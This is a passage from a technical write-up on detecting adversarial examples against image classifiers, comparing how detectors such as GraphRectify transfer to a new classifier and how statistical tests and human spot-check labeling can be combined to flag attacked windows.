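None of the candidate metrics does well on everything. Those that don't depend on the classifier can still be used when the model changes, but what they measure isn't directly connected to the classifier's mistakes.

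#### Moving a detector to a new classifier

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, measured how replacing the classifier affects a feature-based detector. Their detector takes features from four stages of a network and turns each set into a vector of 128 numbers. A small graph network then compares the four vectors and produces a suspicion score.

To move the detector to a new classifier, GraphRectify keeps the graph network fixed and trains new layers that turn the new classifier's features into vectors. Another small network uses the old classifier's vector for the same image as a guide to correct each new vector, changing each entry by at most 0.1.

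The experiments covered three datasets of small images and three pairs of convolutional networks. Four attacks with a budget of 8/255 targeted the classifier and the detector together. These are the average AUCs, first over all amounts of training data for the new classifier and then with only 1% of the data:

| Method | All amounts of data | 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector reused unchanged | 29.9% | 29.9% |
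| New detector trained from scratch | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| GraphRectify | 87.7% | 76.4% |

The reused detector did worse than guessing. Part of the failure is an artifact of the setup. When the new classifier was a MobileNetV2, the feature sizes didn't match, so connecting layers kept their random starting values, and the AUC was 14.1%. But moving between two networks of the same ResNet family still gave AUCs of only 31.1% and 44.4%, so it is unsafe to simply reuse a detector on a new classifier.

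GraphRectify's advantage over retraining is less decisive. It was largest for the move to MobileNetV2, at 85.0% against 78.1%, and disappeared when new data were very scarce, which is when an operator would most want to reuse old work. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify classified only 70.8% of images correctly, compared with 66.5% after retraining. The attacks gave equal weight to the classifier and the detector throughout, so a better-tuned attack might lower both figures. GraphRectify also requires running the old classifier beside the new one, which adds a pass per image.

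VD and PCD avoid much of this problem because they have no trained detector to transfer to a new classifier. The operator can recompute the reference features with the new classifier, and the permutation test still limits false alarms to 5%. But the test's power can drop, as VD's weak results on a wide residual network showed, so the operator must test the metric again after each replacement.

### Combining statistics or deriving one

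No single metric is best, so one option is to use several, as USAD does. This made USAD harder to evade than VD alone, but less powerful when most of the window was clean.

The defender could instead run VD and PCD as separate tests at 2.5% each and flag the window if either rejects. Each test keeps the kernel that suits it, and the total false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% because the two rates can at most add up. If VD's underlying gap in spread is roughly normal, the stricter threshold would lower its power in a window that is 80% clean from 77.8% to about 68%, a loss of about ten points compared with the 43 that USAD's combined statistic lost. With ten tests at 0.5% each, VD's power would fall to roughly half, so this approach works better with a few well-chosen statistics than with a long list.

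The other response is to derive a statistic from something that every successful attack must change. The usual candidates don't qualify, because an attack can succeed without making the image rougher, widening the spread of the features or staying near the decision boundary, although many attacks do at least one of these. Even the frequencies of the predicted labels can stay the same if the attacker turns as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats.

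By definition, a successful attack makes the classifier's label wrong. A detector that reliably recognised wrong labels would need to determine the right ones, which is consistent with Tramèr's result that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

People can supply some of the right labels. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate on clean images. An inspector labels 20 images chosen at random from a window and raises an alarm if the classifier got at least four wrong. The false-alarm rate is about 1.6%. If 30% of the window consists of successful adversarial examples, the inspector raises the alarm about 94% of the time, and the attacker can't avoid it by adjusting features or noise. At a 10% share, however, the detection rate falls to about a third, and labeling takes too much of the inspector's time to be done for every window.

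An automatic detector has to rely on properties that attacks usually change, and for now it is more practical to combine a few of them. The designer should prefer properties that an attacker can restore only by giving up some success against the classifier. PCD looks more promising than VD in this respect because it lost much less of its power under adaptive PGD, but it is still unknown whether an attacker has to give up any success to restore the noise response.
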